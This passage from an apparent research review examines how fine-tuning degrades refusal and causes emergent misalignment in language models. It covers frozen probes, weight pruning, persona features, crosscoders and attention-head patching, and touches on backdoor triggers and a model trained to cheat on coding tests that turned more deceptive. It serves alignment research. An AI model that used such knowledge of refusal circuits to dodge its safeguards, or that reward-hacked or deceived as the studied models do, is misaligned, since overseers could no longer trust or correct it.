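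Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors borrow existing components, as the language triggers they studied do. To test this, an investigator could map the units involved in ordinary refusal and in triggered refusal separately, without penalizing overlap, and compare the overlap with that between random sets of the same size. If the backdoor was planted by fine-tuning, the original model is also available, so the investigator could check whether the shared units already took part in refusal before the poisoned training.

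## Checking whether the model still recognises harmful requests

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals in general, not only when a trigger is present. The rate at which the model complies with harmful requests measures how much refusal it has lost, but doesn't explain why. The model may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them and answer anyway. If it no longer distinguishes them, an investigator should look for damage in the components that represent what the request asks for. If it still does, the damage is more likely to be in the components that turn this information into a refusal.

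### What a frozen probe measures

To tell the two cases apart, researchers read the model's activations as well as its answers. A linear probe takes the residual stream at one layer and token position and computes a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = w^{\top}\tilde h + b$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the activation after a fixed rescaling. Fitting the probe means choosing $w$ and $b$ so that harmful requests score high and harmless ones score low. For a frozen probe, the investigator fits $w$ and $b$ on the original model and applies them unchanged to the fine-tuned model.

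Refitting the probe on the fine-tuned model would show whether the activations still distinguish harmful from harmless requests, but not whether they do so in the same way as before. Suppose an activation has only two values, and the original model puts harmless requests at (0, 0) and harmful ones at (1, 0), so the probe uses the first value. If fine-tuning moves the harmful requests to (0, 1), a refitted probe can separate the groups perfectly using the second value. The frozen probe gives both groups the same score, and any later component that still reads only the first value can't distinguish them either. Success with a frozen probe is therefore stronger evidence that the model still recognises harmful requests. If the frozen probe fails, refitting can show whether the distinction has disappeared or merely moved.

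One measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. AUROC hardly registers a change between two groups that start far apart. The separation $d'$ does, because it measures the distance between the groups' average scores $\mu$ in units of their pooled standard deviation $\sigma$. Retention compares this separation before and after fine-tuning:

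$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}}$$

If the scores are normally distributed and $d'$ falls from 8 to 4, retention is 0.5, but AUROC falls only from about 1.000 to 0.998.

The result of a probe also depends on which token it reads. A chat template adds a few fixed tokens after the user's request to hand the turn to the assistant. The model has processed the whole request by the request's last token, and it computes the first token of its answer at the template's last token. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that chat models encode harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the template. An investigator who probes only the end of the template could therefore mistake a weaker tendency to refuse for a failure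 to recognise harm.

### Frozen probes in 138 fine-tuned models

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, used frozen probes at both positions. They fine-tuned eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets, three of general or coding instructions and two of mathematics or medical questions. They used LoRA with three random seeds for each combination of model and dataset, which produced 120 models. They also fully fine-tuned two of the eight chat models on the instruction data, which produced 18 more.

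The researchers fitted the probes on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests and tested them on 288 of each. They counted refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests that a model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 models. Instruction data caused nearly all of these cases.

| | Request's last token | Template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest AUROC in any fine-tuned model | 0.9987 | 0.981 |
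| Median retention where refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Median retention where refusal held | 1.01 | 0.87 |

Retention at the request's last token stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models. It was 1.03 even in a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

At the template's last token, harmful requests moved towards the harmless side while harmless requests stayed where they were. Where refusal weakened, the gap between the two groups' average scores fell to a median of 0.53 of its original size, and the scores became 1.30 times as spread out. 0.53 divided by 1.30 is 0.41, which roughly accounts for the median retention of 0.38. The original model's threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this position, compared with at most 3% at the request.

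Retention at the template's last token was lower in models whose harmful compliance had risen more. The Spearman correlation between the two was −0.87 across all the models, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. But the same retention can accompany different rises in compliance in different models. Five versions of Gemma-3-12B retained only 0.42 to 0.50 although their compliance had risen by at most 8 points, while versions of Qwen3-32B with rises of 11 to 20 points retained 0.57 to 0.76.

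One of the requests asked for instructions for robbing a bank. Cao and colleagues scored it on a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused, and the request scored 1.02 at the template's last token. After fine-tuning on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the score fell to 0.52 and the model began its answer with a plan for the robbery. After the same amount of training on mathematics problems, the score was 1.01 and the model still refused. At the request's last token, the probe classified the request as harmful in both fine-tuned versions.

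The same pattern appeared across requests within a model. At the template's last token, the harmful requests that models complied with scored a median of 0.39, and those they refused scored 0.62. At the request's last token, the ones they complied with still scored 0.95. Lower scores at the template's last token only tended to accompany compliance. One request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria fell from 0.97 to 0.30, and the model still refused it.

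### Control probes and what the readout means

Fine-tuning might change everything encoded at the template's last token. If so, the fall in the harmfulness score would have little to do with refusal. To check this, Cao and colleagues fitted another frozen probe to predict whether a request was longer than the median for its class, a property unrelated to harm. The probe's median retention was 0.99 at the request's last token. At the template's last token, it was 0.58 where refusal weakened and 0.72 where refusal held.

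So this position does change generally, but the harmfulness readout fell further than the length readout where refusal weakened and less where refusal held. Within each of the eight original models, every LoRA version with weakened refusal had lower harmfulness retention than every version whose refusal held. The length probe separated the two groups in only two models.

Where refusal had weakened, refitting the harmfulness probe at the template's last token raised its retention from 0.38 to 0.67. Some of the information about harmfulness had therefore moved to a different direction, and some could no longer be recovered even with a new linear probe.

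The probe at the template position may not measure harmfulness. Cao and colleagues tested it on harmless requests written to look harmful, which chat models often refuse. In the original models, it flagged 47% to 83% of these requests as harmful, while the probe at the request's last token flagged 1% to 6%. The template probe seems to measure something close to the tendency to refuse, which would explain why its readout weakens along with refusal. The stable readout at the request's last token is better evidence of whether the models still recognise harmful requests.

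That evidence is also limited because the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so a probe could separate them partly by style. The result held for pairs of requests with equal word counts. On requests from datasets the probe had never seen, however, AUROC was only 0.83 to 0.96 even in the original models. Fine-tuning preserved most of the distinction on these datasets, with median retention at the request of 0.84 where refusal weakened and 0.94 where it held.

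A probe also shows only what an investigator can decode from an activation, which the model may not use. Information about harmfulness might survive at the request even if the model's refusals never depended on it. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position. Cross-model patching could test the causal role of the template's last token by inserting the original model's activation there into the fine-tuned model and checking whether refusal returns.

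In the LoRA versions of Llama-3.1-8B with weakened refusal, the MLP outputs at the template's last token retained 24% to 28% of the separation, and the attention outputs retained 36% to 37%. The MLP layers lost more, but their loss must also originate in the attention heads, because LoRA changed only the attention weights.

### Does harmful data do the same?

That study used only harmless training data, so it may not represent toxic fine-tuning. The evidence on harmful data is similar but less complete. According to Cao and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests and found that the harmfulness readout at the end of the request barely changed. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) found that after harmful fine-tuning, a frozen probe at the template's last token still mostly ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, although its threshold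 no longer worked.

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models then complied with 97% to 98% of a set of harmful cybersecurity requests. Probes for harmfulness at the last token of the prompt still had an AUROC above 0.97 in the late layers. But the researchers fitted separate probes for the original and fine-tuned models, so this shows only that information about harmfulness was still present in some form.

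They also found that harmful fine-tuning turned the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests by an average of 54.4° across five models, which suggests that the representation of harmfulness had moved. If the distance between the two groups' averages stayed the same, projecting onto the old direction would preserve only $\cos 54.4^\circ \approx 0.58$ of that distance. In Llama-3.2-3B, where the direction turned by 72°, it would preserve 0.31. A refitted probe can follow such a turn, so its high AUROC is consistent with a large loss under a frozen probe.

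After harmful fine-tuning, refusal can also fail partway through an answer. In one corrupted model, Tian and colleagues examined 32 harmful requests for which the probability of opening with a refusal was above 0.9. In 22 of them, the model began to refuse and then supplied harmful content. A probe at the template's last token measures the model's state before the first word of the answer, so it could easily miss this failure.

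Tian and colleagues also looked for individual neurons that harmful fine-tuning suppresses. In each of the five original models, they fitted probes to the MLP neurons and selected the neurons with unusually large positive weights for harmfulness, which gave 1,498 to 4,524 neurons per model. After harmful fine-tuning, 43.7% to 55.2% of these neurons were less active on harmful requests. They describe this as extensive suppression of safety-associated neurons.

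The figures don't support that description. If fine-tuning moved each neuron's activity up or down at random, about half the neurons would become less active, and in four of the five models fewer than half did. The percentages also don't show how far each neuron's activity fell, and the researchers don't compare these neurons with others in the same layers. These neurons may still matter for refusal. A fair test would compare them with random neurons and then restore their original activity in the corrupted model.

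### A separate mechanism for generating harmful answers

A model that stops refusing must also be able to write the harmful answer. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights behind this ability in models that still had their safety training. They collected harmful answers from versions of the models with refusal disabled, and scored each weight $w$ by

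$$I(w) = w\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{request})$$

Like attribution patching, this score is a linear estimate, in this case of the effect of setting the weight to zero. A strongly negative score means that removing the weight should make the harmful answer less probable. The researchers removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that were also important for ordinary instructions.

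Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion, was enough to make the models' answers less harmful. To make sure that the pruned models weren't just refusing more, Orgad and colleagues also disabled refusal and started each answer with a compliant opening. In three models, pruning still lowered a harmfulness score by 82% to 95%, while accuracy on a trivia test fell by at most five percentage points.

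The weights were largely shared across types of harm. Pruning those identified from malware requests, for example, also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. To avoid overlap, Orgad and colleagues excluded requests that belonged to both the category used for pruning and the one used for testing.

They also conclude that generating harmful content is separate from recognising it. The pruned models could still identify harmful requests and explain the danger, though not quite as well as before, and these abilities fell far less than harmful generation did. Pruned Llama-3.1-8B labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%, and the average quality of Qwen2.5-14B's explanations fell from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 5. The pruned models also refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful, so the researchers had to supply the beginning of the answer to measure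 this ability.

These experiments removed weights from safety-trained models, so they don't show which weights toxic fine-tuning changes. Orgad and colleagues came closer to testing this by fine-tuning pruned and unpruned models on Dolly, one of the harmless instruction sets that Cao and colleagues also used. After fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B had a harmfulness score of 0.30 without pruning and 0.04 with it, so most of the harmful answers depended on the removed weights. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.22 without pruning and 0.15 with it, which suggests that the larger model had another way to produce such answers or relearned one during fine-tuning.

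The ability to write harmful answers is already present before fine-tuning, so a model can become harmful without any change to the components that supply that ability. If ablating these components in a corrupted model stops the harmful answers, this shows that the behaviour depends on them, but not that fine-tuning altered them.

### At what depth is refusal lost?

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, compared whole layers before and after fine-tuning. They used linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similarly two models arrange the same set of inputs. If each row of $X$ and $Y$ holds one input's activation in the original and fine-tuned model, with the column averages subtracted, then

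$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The value is 1 if the inputs keep the same positions relative to one another, even if the whole arrangement has rotated. A frozen probe could fail after such a rotation, so CKA and frozen probes can disagree about whether a layer has changed.

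A layer may change simply because the model has learned a new format. Zhu and colleagues therefore divided the CKA distance ($1 - \mathrm{CKA}$) on harmful inputs by the distance on harmless ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the ratio peaked at 1.25 to 1.50 in layers 15 to 19. In the 3B model, which has 36 layers, it peaked in layers 20 to 26, reaching 2.27. In these layers, representations of harmful inputs changed most relative to those of harmless inputs, though the largest overall change may have been elsewhere.

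The training data was again harmless, with 10,000 reasoning examples, mostly in mathematics and code. Training on them raised the rate of harmful answers from 13% to 25% in the 7B model and from 10% to 20% in the 3B model. The 14B model and two models from other families didn't show the same combination of weaker safety and preserved reasoning, so the result may not apply widely.

Zhu and colleagues also fitted probes in every layer. After fine-tuning, a probe that separated harmful from harmless inputs still had an accuracy of 0.98, but one that predicted whether the model would refuse did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. They conclude that the model still recognises harm but no longer acts on it. The first result fits the evidence from frozen probes. The second may have a simpler explanation, because these models had learned to write out long reasoning before answering.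 If they now decide whether to refuse during that reasoning, a probe applied to the prompt could not detect the decision.

Orgad and colleagues studied the role of depth by pruning weights in only some layers. In all three of their models, removing the refusal weights from just five to seven consecutive layers, between the middle third and the upper half of the network, disabled refusal about as well as removing them from every layer. The weights for generating harmful answers were more spread out. In Llama-3.1-8B, pruning them in half of the layers could be enough to suppress harmful answers, but no range of eight layers came close, and in the two Qwen models even half wasn't enough.

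*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) concludes that safety training mainly affects early layers, much earlier than those discussed above. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, including refusing harmful requests, and used sparse autoencoders trained on the original model to see which features changed. Of the model's 26 layers, safety training "flipped" 30 features between active and inactive at layer 7 but only 10 at layer 22. It was the only task that flipped more features at layer 7 than at layer 22.

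The feature counts, 30 at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, result from Chopra's method. Chopra found the main directions in which activations had shifted, selected those that flipped unusually many features, and listed the top ten features for each. Safety training had three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Only two of the 30 features at layer 7 were related to safety. Chopra also measured the change more directly, using the cosine similarity of all feature activations before and after training. The similarity was 0.90 at layer 7 and 0.71 at layer 22, so layer 22 changed more by this measure, despite having fewer listed features.

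| Measurement | Source | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Template readout differs between weakened and intact refusal | Cao and colleagues | Begins at 30% to 69% of depth, strongest in the last third |
| Harmful inputs change more than harmless ones | Zhu and colleagues | Just past the middle |
| Pruning refusal weights disables refusal | Orgad and colleagues | Five to seven layers, around or above the middle |
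| Pruning generation weights stops harmful answers | Orgad and colleagues | No short range of layers |
| Features change after safety training | Chopra | More flips listed early, lower similarity late |

The first three results agree fairly well that the middle and upper-middle layers matter for refusal, although they come from different models and methods. The spread of the generation weights is consistent with this, because writing an answer differs from deciding whether to give one. Chopra's early-layer result conflicts with the first three, but the evidence for it is weak, and it concerns training a model to refuse rather than how a model stops refusing.

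None of these measurements shows where toxic fine-tuning changed the weights in ways that weaken refusal. Swapping weights between the original and fine-tuned models, a few layers at a time, could help locate these changes.

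## Tracing emergent misalignment to directions, features and heads

Emergent misalignment is harder to trace than a corrupted task because no single wrong token marks it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Another answer might be harmful in a completely different way, so investigators can't trace the damage with a logit difference between two tokens and have to score whole answers.

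### Scoring whole answers

Most researchers ask the model open-ended questions and have another language model judge the answers. Betley and colleagues introduced the usual version, which has eight questions. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50.

The coherence condition keeps incoherent models from being counted as misaligned. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary human-written answers, harmful and incoherent answers appeared together within five to ten training steps. Once they set a limit on incoherence, misalignment was below 1% for every such dataset.

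The cut-offs are arbitrary, and the judge is imperfect. When *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) moved the misalignment cut-off from 50 to 90, the rates changed, but the pattern before and after fine-tuning stayed the same in all four models. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared their judge's scores with a human's on 200 answers and found a correlation of only 0.60. Rates are therefore hard to compare across studies, but comparisons within one study are safer.

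A single rate also hides what kind of harm a model does. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored the 104 results on eight separate behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They left out test questions from the same domain as the training data. For each behaviour, they divided the rise in its rate $r$ by the largest rise that was possible:

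$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{fine-tuned}} - r_{\text{original}}}{1 - r_{\text{original}}}$$

If deceptive answers rise from 60% to 80%, for example, the shift is 0.5, because the rate has risen by half of the possible 40 points. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates on the usual eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on those questions, although discrimination had shifted by 0.18.

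The single rate followed the overall size of the change well, with a correlation of 0.84. It is a reasonable check of whether an intervention helps, but two models with the same rate may still need different explanations. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs may account for some of the variation.

Another measure needs no judge. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, gave each test prompt $x$ a fixed misaligned answer $y^m$ and a fixed aligned answer $y^a$, then calculated how probable the model found each one. They averaged the log-probability over an answer's tokens, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long:

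$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad S = q(y^m \mid x) - q(y^a \mid x)$$

A positive $S$ means the model favours the misaligned answer. Fine-tuning on three kinds of harmful advice raised $S$ by an average of 0.41 to 0.47 across 50 prompts, so the typical token of the misaligned answer became 1.5 to 1.6 times as probable relative to the typical token of the aligned one.

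This measure is quick and exact, but it is a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves, because each fixed answer is only one of many the model could give. On the nine prompts of the final test, the three corrupted models had almost no preference between the fixed answers, with averages from −0.022 to 0.013. When the models wrote their own answers to the same prompts, 39% to 51% of those answers were misaligned.

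### A direction shared by several fine-tunes

The simplest way to look for the cause is to average activations. An investigator runs the corrupted model on misaligned and aligned answers, averages the residual stream at one layer over each group, and subtracts:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{misaligned}} - \bar h_{\text{aligned}}$$

There are two common ways to test whether this direction affects behaviour. Steering adds a multiple of $v$ to the residual stream. Ablating the direction removes whatever part of the stream lies along it, which with $\hat v$ as $v$ scaled to length 1 is

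$$h' = h - (h^{\top}\hat v)\,\hat v$$

In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues steered a model with a misalignment direction and also ablated that direction. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues report that steering made an aligned model misaligned, and ablation made many different misaligned models more aligned. Li and colleagues add that directions from models trained on different datasets were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. This suggested that the fine-tunes had all converged on one internal representation of misalignment.

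The models came from work by Edward Turner and colleagues, who looked for the smallest change that produces emergent misalignment. They found emergent misalignment in models with only half a billion parameters, and a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix could be enough to cause it. A model with 14 billion parameters could give 40% misaligned answers while remaining 99% coherent.

A rank-1 adapter is useful for tracing because its matrices $B$ and $A$ shrink to single vectors, $b$ and $a$. Apart from a constant, it changes the matrix's output by

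$$BAx = b\,(a^{\top}x)$$

The input affects only how much of $b$ the adapter adds. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a cosine of only 0.04 between $b$ and the misalignment direction for a matrix that writes to the residual stream. That is more than expected by chance in 5,120 dimensions, but the two are still almost at right angles. Removing the misalignment direction from the adapter's own update lowered misalignment only from 17% to 13%. The difference vectors became more alike in later layers, reaching a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40.

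Later layers therefore seem to compute most of the misalignment direction from something else the adapter writes. An investigator can easily detect and control the damage using this direction, but it may appear several layers after the place that training changed.

The evidence for convergence is also narrow. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* points out that all the fine-tunes started from the same released model. The datasets were also similar, with most consisting of users asking for advice and getting bad advice. Li and colleagues compared directions across datasets with different formats, including versions of the same content that they had rewritten as code.

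| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and the aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

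The direction therefore partly captures the format of the training data. Bad medical advice and a stated liking for out-of-tune recorder solos produce nearly the same direction, though they have little in common except that both are chat.

The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave 4.48% misaligned answers. Ablating its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. Without the same test on random directions, it is hard to tell whether the insecure-code direction has a specific effect or whether ablating many other directions would also increase misalignment. Either way, we can't assume that a direction found in one corrupted model is safe to use for repairing another.

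### The toxic persona feature

A single direction mixes together everything that differs on average between two sets of answers, including their style. Sparse autoencoders can separate some of these differences by rewriting each activation as a constant $c$ plus a sum of a few features, each with a direction $d_i$ and an activation $a_i$:

$$h \approx c + \sum_i a_i(h)\, d_i$$

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o as it read pretraining text. They ran GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions on 44 prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning. They steered with each of the top 1,000 features separately and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while making no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

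The strongest was feature 10, the "toxic persona" feature. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that ask a model to take on a persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers like those of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the corrupted models made them more aligned. Several of the other nine concern sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

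The ten features that best controlled misalignment ranked from 10th to 573rd by increase in activation, so none of the nine features that rose most was among them. An investigator who looked only at the largest increases would have missed the toxic persona.

Different features also produce different harms. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors. The corrupted models had different mixtures of active features, and the insecure-code model's mixture was the most unusual. These differences fit the variety of behaviour that Domingues and colleagues measured. None of the corrupted models showed the same pattern of behaviour as steering with any single feature produced, so the toxic persona doesn't fully explain any of them.

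Measuring the toxic persona feature can reveal changes in a model that don't show up when its answers are graded. When 5% of the training data was insecure code or subtly wrong health advice, the feature was already clearly more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when wrong examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on others.

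### Repeating the comparison on open models

GPT-4o's weights are not public, so other researchers can't check these results directly. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers. They then compared it with the clean control described earlier, a copy fine-tuned on *good* answers from the same domain, rather than with the original model.

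Only 7% to 27% of features changed under either harmful or harmless fine-tuning, so the share specific to misalignment may be much lower. A small fraction of the changed features accounted for most of the total change. Among the 200 features with the largest rises and the 200 with the largest falls, most had no obvious connection with harm and concerned things such as conversation structure. The relevant features that rose included those for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity fell.

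From these lists, Vetter and colleagues chose 126 features whose descriptions seemed relevant. Steering with 25 of them (20%) produced coherent misalignment in models fine-tuned on good answers. As in GPT-4o, how much a feature had changed did not predict how well steering with it produced misalignment. The descriptions were a better guide, as the chosen features produced average misalignment rates of 2.2% to 4.6% in the three models tested, compared with 0.06% to 0.20% for random features from the same lists.

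Steering with the best feature, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, whereas fine-tuning the same model produced at most 35%. This is strong evidence that the feature *can* cause misalignment, but it doesn't show how much of the damage from fine-tuning the feature causes, because researchers choose the steering strength that works best, and it may be much larger than the change that fine-tuning made. To measure the feature's share, one could restore its activation in the corrupted model to its level before fine-tuning and leave every other feature unchanged.

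Steering to reduce misalignment gave mixed results. Subtracting a Gemma 2 feature for grandiose declarations brought misalignment down to about 1%. But the features that best produced misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably reduce it. Adding a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty to the medical version of Gemma 2 cut misalignment from 27.5% to 1.25%. Fine-tuning had suppressed that feature, but the loss of polite hedging seems unlikely to have been the main cause of the misalignment.

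### Why ordinary crosscoders miss narrow fine-tuning

An autoencoder trained on the original model can show its existing features becoming stronger or weaker, but it can't show a feature that only the fine-tuned model has. Crosscoders can in principle find both. They describe the activations of two models, $a$ from the original and $b$ from the fine-tuned one, with one shared list of feature activations $z$ and a separate decoder for each model:

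$$\hat a = W_{\text{orig}}\,z, \qquad \hat b = W_{\text{ft}}\,z$$

Each feature has one vector in each model's decoder. If the two vectors are equally long, both models use the feature, but if one is much longer, the feature belongs mainly to that model.

This works poorly after narrow fine-tuning because crosscoder training minimises the error in reconstructing both activations with only a limited number of features active at once. Suppose a common feature adds a vector of length 10 at every token, while fine-tuning adds a vector of length 1 at one token in a hundred. Leaving out the common feature adds a squared error of 100 per token, and leaving out the new one adds an average of 0.01. Training will then use the limited features for the common patterns, even if the rare one causes all the harmful behaviour.

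Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a second objective, which is to reconstruct the *difference* between the two activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \left\lVert (b - a) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{orig}})\begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ z_{\Delta} \end{bmatrix} \right\rVert^2$$

In the invented example, the common feature cancels in $b - a$ and only the new one remains. Kassem and colleagues also reserved 20% of the features for what the models share. The zero in the equation excludes these features from the new objective, so the remaining features, $z_\Delta$, must account for the difference. To make that difference larger, they ran both models on answers that each had generated to general prompts.

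Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, including emergently misaligned ones and others trained on false facts or a secret word. In each one, it found at least one feature that controlled the trained behaviour. An earlier design that also reserves shared features succeeded in six, and a standard crosscoder with up to 400 active features succeeded in four. Because a method built to find differences might produce false ones, they also ran it on two identical copies of a model. Every feature had nearly equal decoders, with ratios between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 is exactly equal.

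In the emergently misaligned versions of Llama and Qwen, the method found two important features. Adding the first to the original model made it misaligned. Subtracting it from the corrupted model reduced misalignment, but the effect was weaker. The second feature controlled refusal. Adding it made the models refuse even harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. Fine-tuning on harmful advice therefore also affected refusal, through a separate direction. This fits the earlier finding that weakened refusal and emergent misalignment can occur without each other.

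### Shared attention heads in three corrupted models

Directions and features describe the state of the residual stream but don't show which components produced it. Haseeb and Tahir traced one such direction back to attention heads. They used LoRA to fine-tune three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (36 layers of 16 heads), one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. On 168 prompts from outside these domains, the three models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

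For each corrupted model, the researchers calculated a misalignment direction $\hat v$ from 50 pairs of fixed answers. They chose layer 23 for the tracing because the state at the end of the prompt had turned a long way towards this direction there in all three models. Then they used cross-model patching, inserting one head's output from the corrupted model into the original at every token of the prompt. A head's score is the resulting change in cosine similarity at layer 23:

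$$R(H) = \cos\!\left(h^{\text{orig}\,\leftarrow H},\, \hat v\right) - \cos\!\left(h^{\text{orig}},\, \hat v\right)$$

Here $h^{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's state at the last token of the prompt, and $h^{\text{orig}\,\leftarrow H}$ is the same state after the insertion. If head $H$ raises the cosine from 0.10 to 0.11, its score is 0.01. Haseeb and Tahir call this score "restoration" because the insertion restores part of the corrupted state, but the method is an insertion test in the sense used earlier.

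They ranked all 368 heads in the layers below layer 23 by their average score over 50 prompts. Three heads were in the top five for every model.

| Fine-tuned on | Top five heads |
|---|---|
| Medical advice | **21.4**, **21.1**, 20.8, 17.3, **18.3** |
| Financial advice | **21.1**, **21.4**, 19.13, **18.3**, 22.3 |
| Extreme sports | **21.1**, **21.4**, **18.3**, 18.0, 21.3 |

Chance can't explain this overlap. Every head on the lists is in layers 17 to 22, just below the layer used for tracing. Even if the three lists were drawn at random from the 96 heads in those layers, they would share only about 0.01 heads on average.

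However, some of this overlap may arise because all three directions come from the same 50 pairs of answers, processed by three variants of one model. The directions would probably be similar whatever the fine-tuning had done, and the heads that write along them might then be the same too. Haseeb and Tahir trained a fourth model on harmless medical advice, but used it only to test heads they had already selected. Ranking that model's heads in the same way would show whether the same three heads also rank highly after harmless fine-tuning.

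The restoration test provides stronger evidence. As each corrupted model generated its answers, the researchers replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those of the original model run on the same text. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Misaligned answers | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
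| Top five heads restored | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads restored (average) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

Restoring five heads removed about three quarters of the misaligned answers in the finance and sports models. The models didn't become less coherent, and their scores on 30 simple mathematics questions changed by at most one. The evidence is weaker for the medical model, where restoring random heads also helped slightly. Restoring the selected heads helped by 10.6 percentage points more than restoring random ones (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 20.2).

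The researchers then asked whether the three shared heads do the same job in each model. They put the heads' outputs from one corrupted model, the donor, into another, the target, and measured the preference $S$ for the fixed misaligned answer. The recovery is the share of the target's own head effect that the donor's heads reproduce:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{S_{\text{donor heads}} - S_{\text{original heads}}}{S_{\text{own heads}} - S_{\text{original heads}}}$$

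In the finance model, $S$ averaged 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original model's heads and −0.037 with the medical model's heads. The medical model's heads therefore recovered 0.070 of the 0.120 difference between the first two, or 0.58. Averaging prompt by prompt, as Haseeb and Tahir did, gives 0.59.

| Donor | Into medical | Into finance | Into sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
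| Finance | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Sports | 1.19 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

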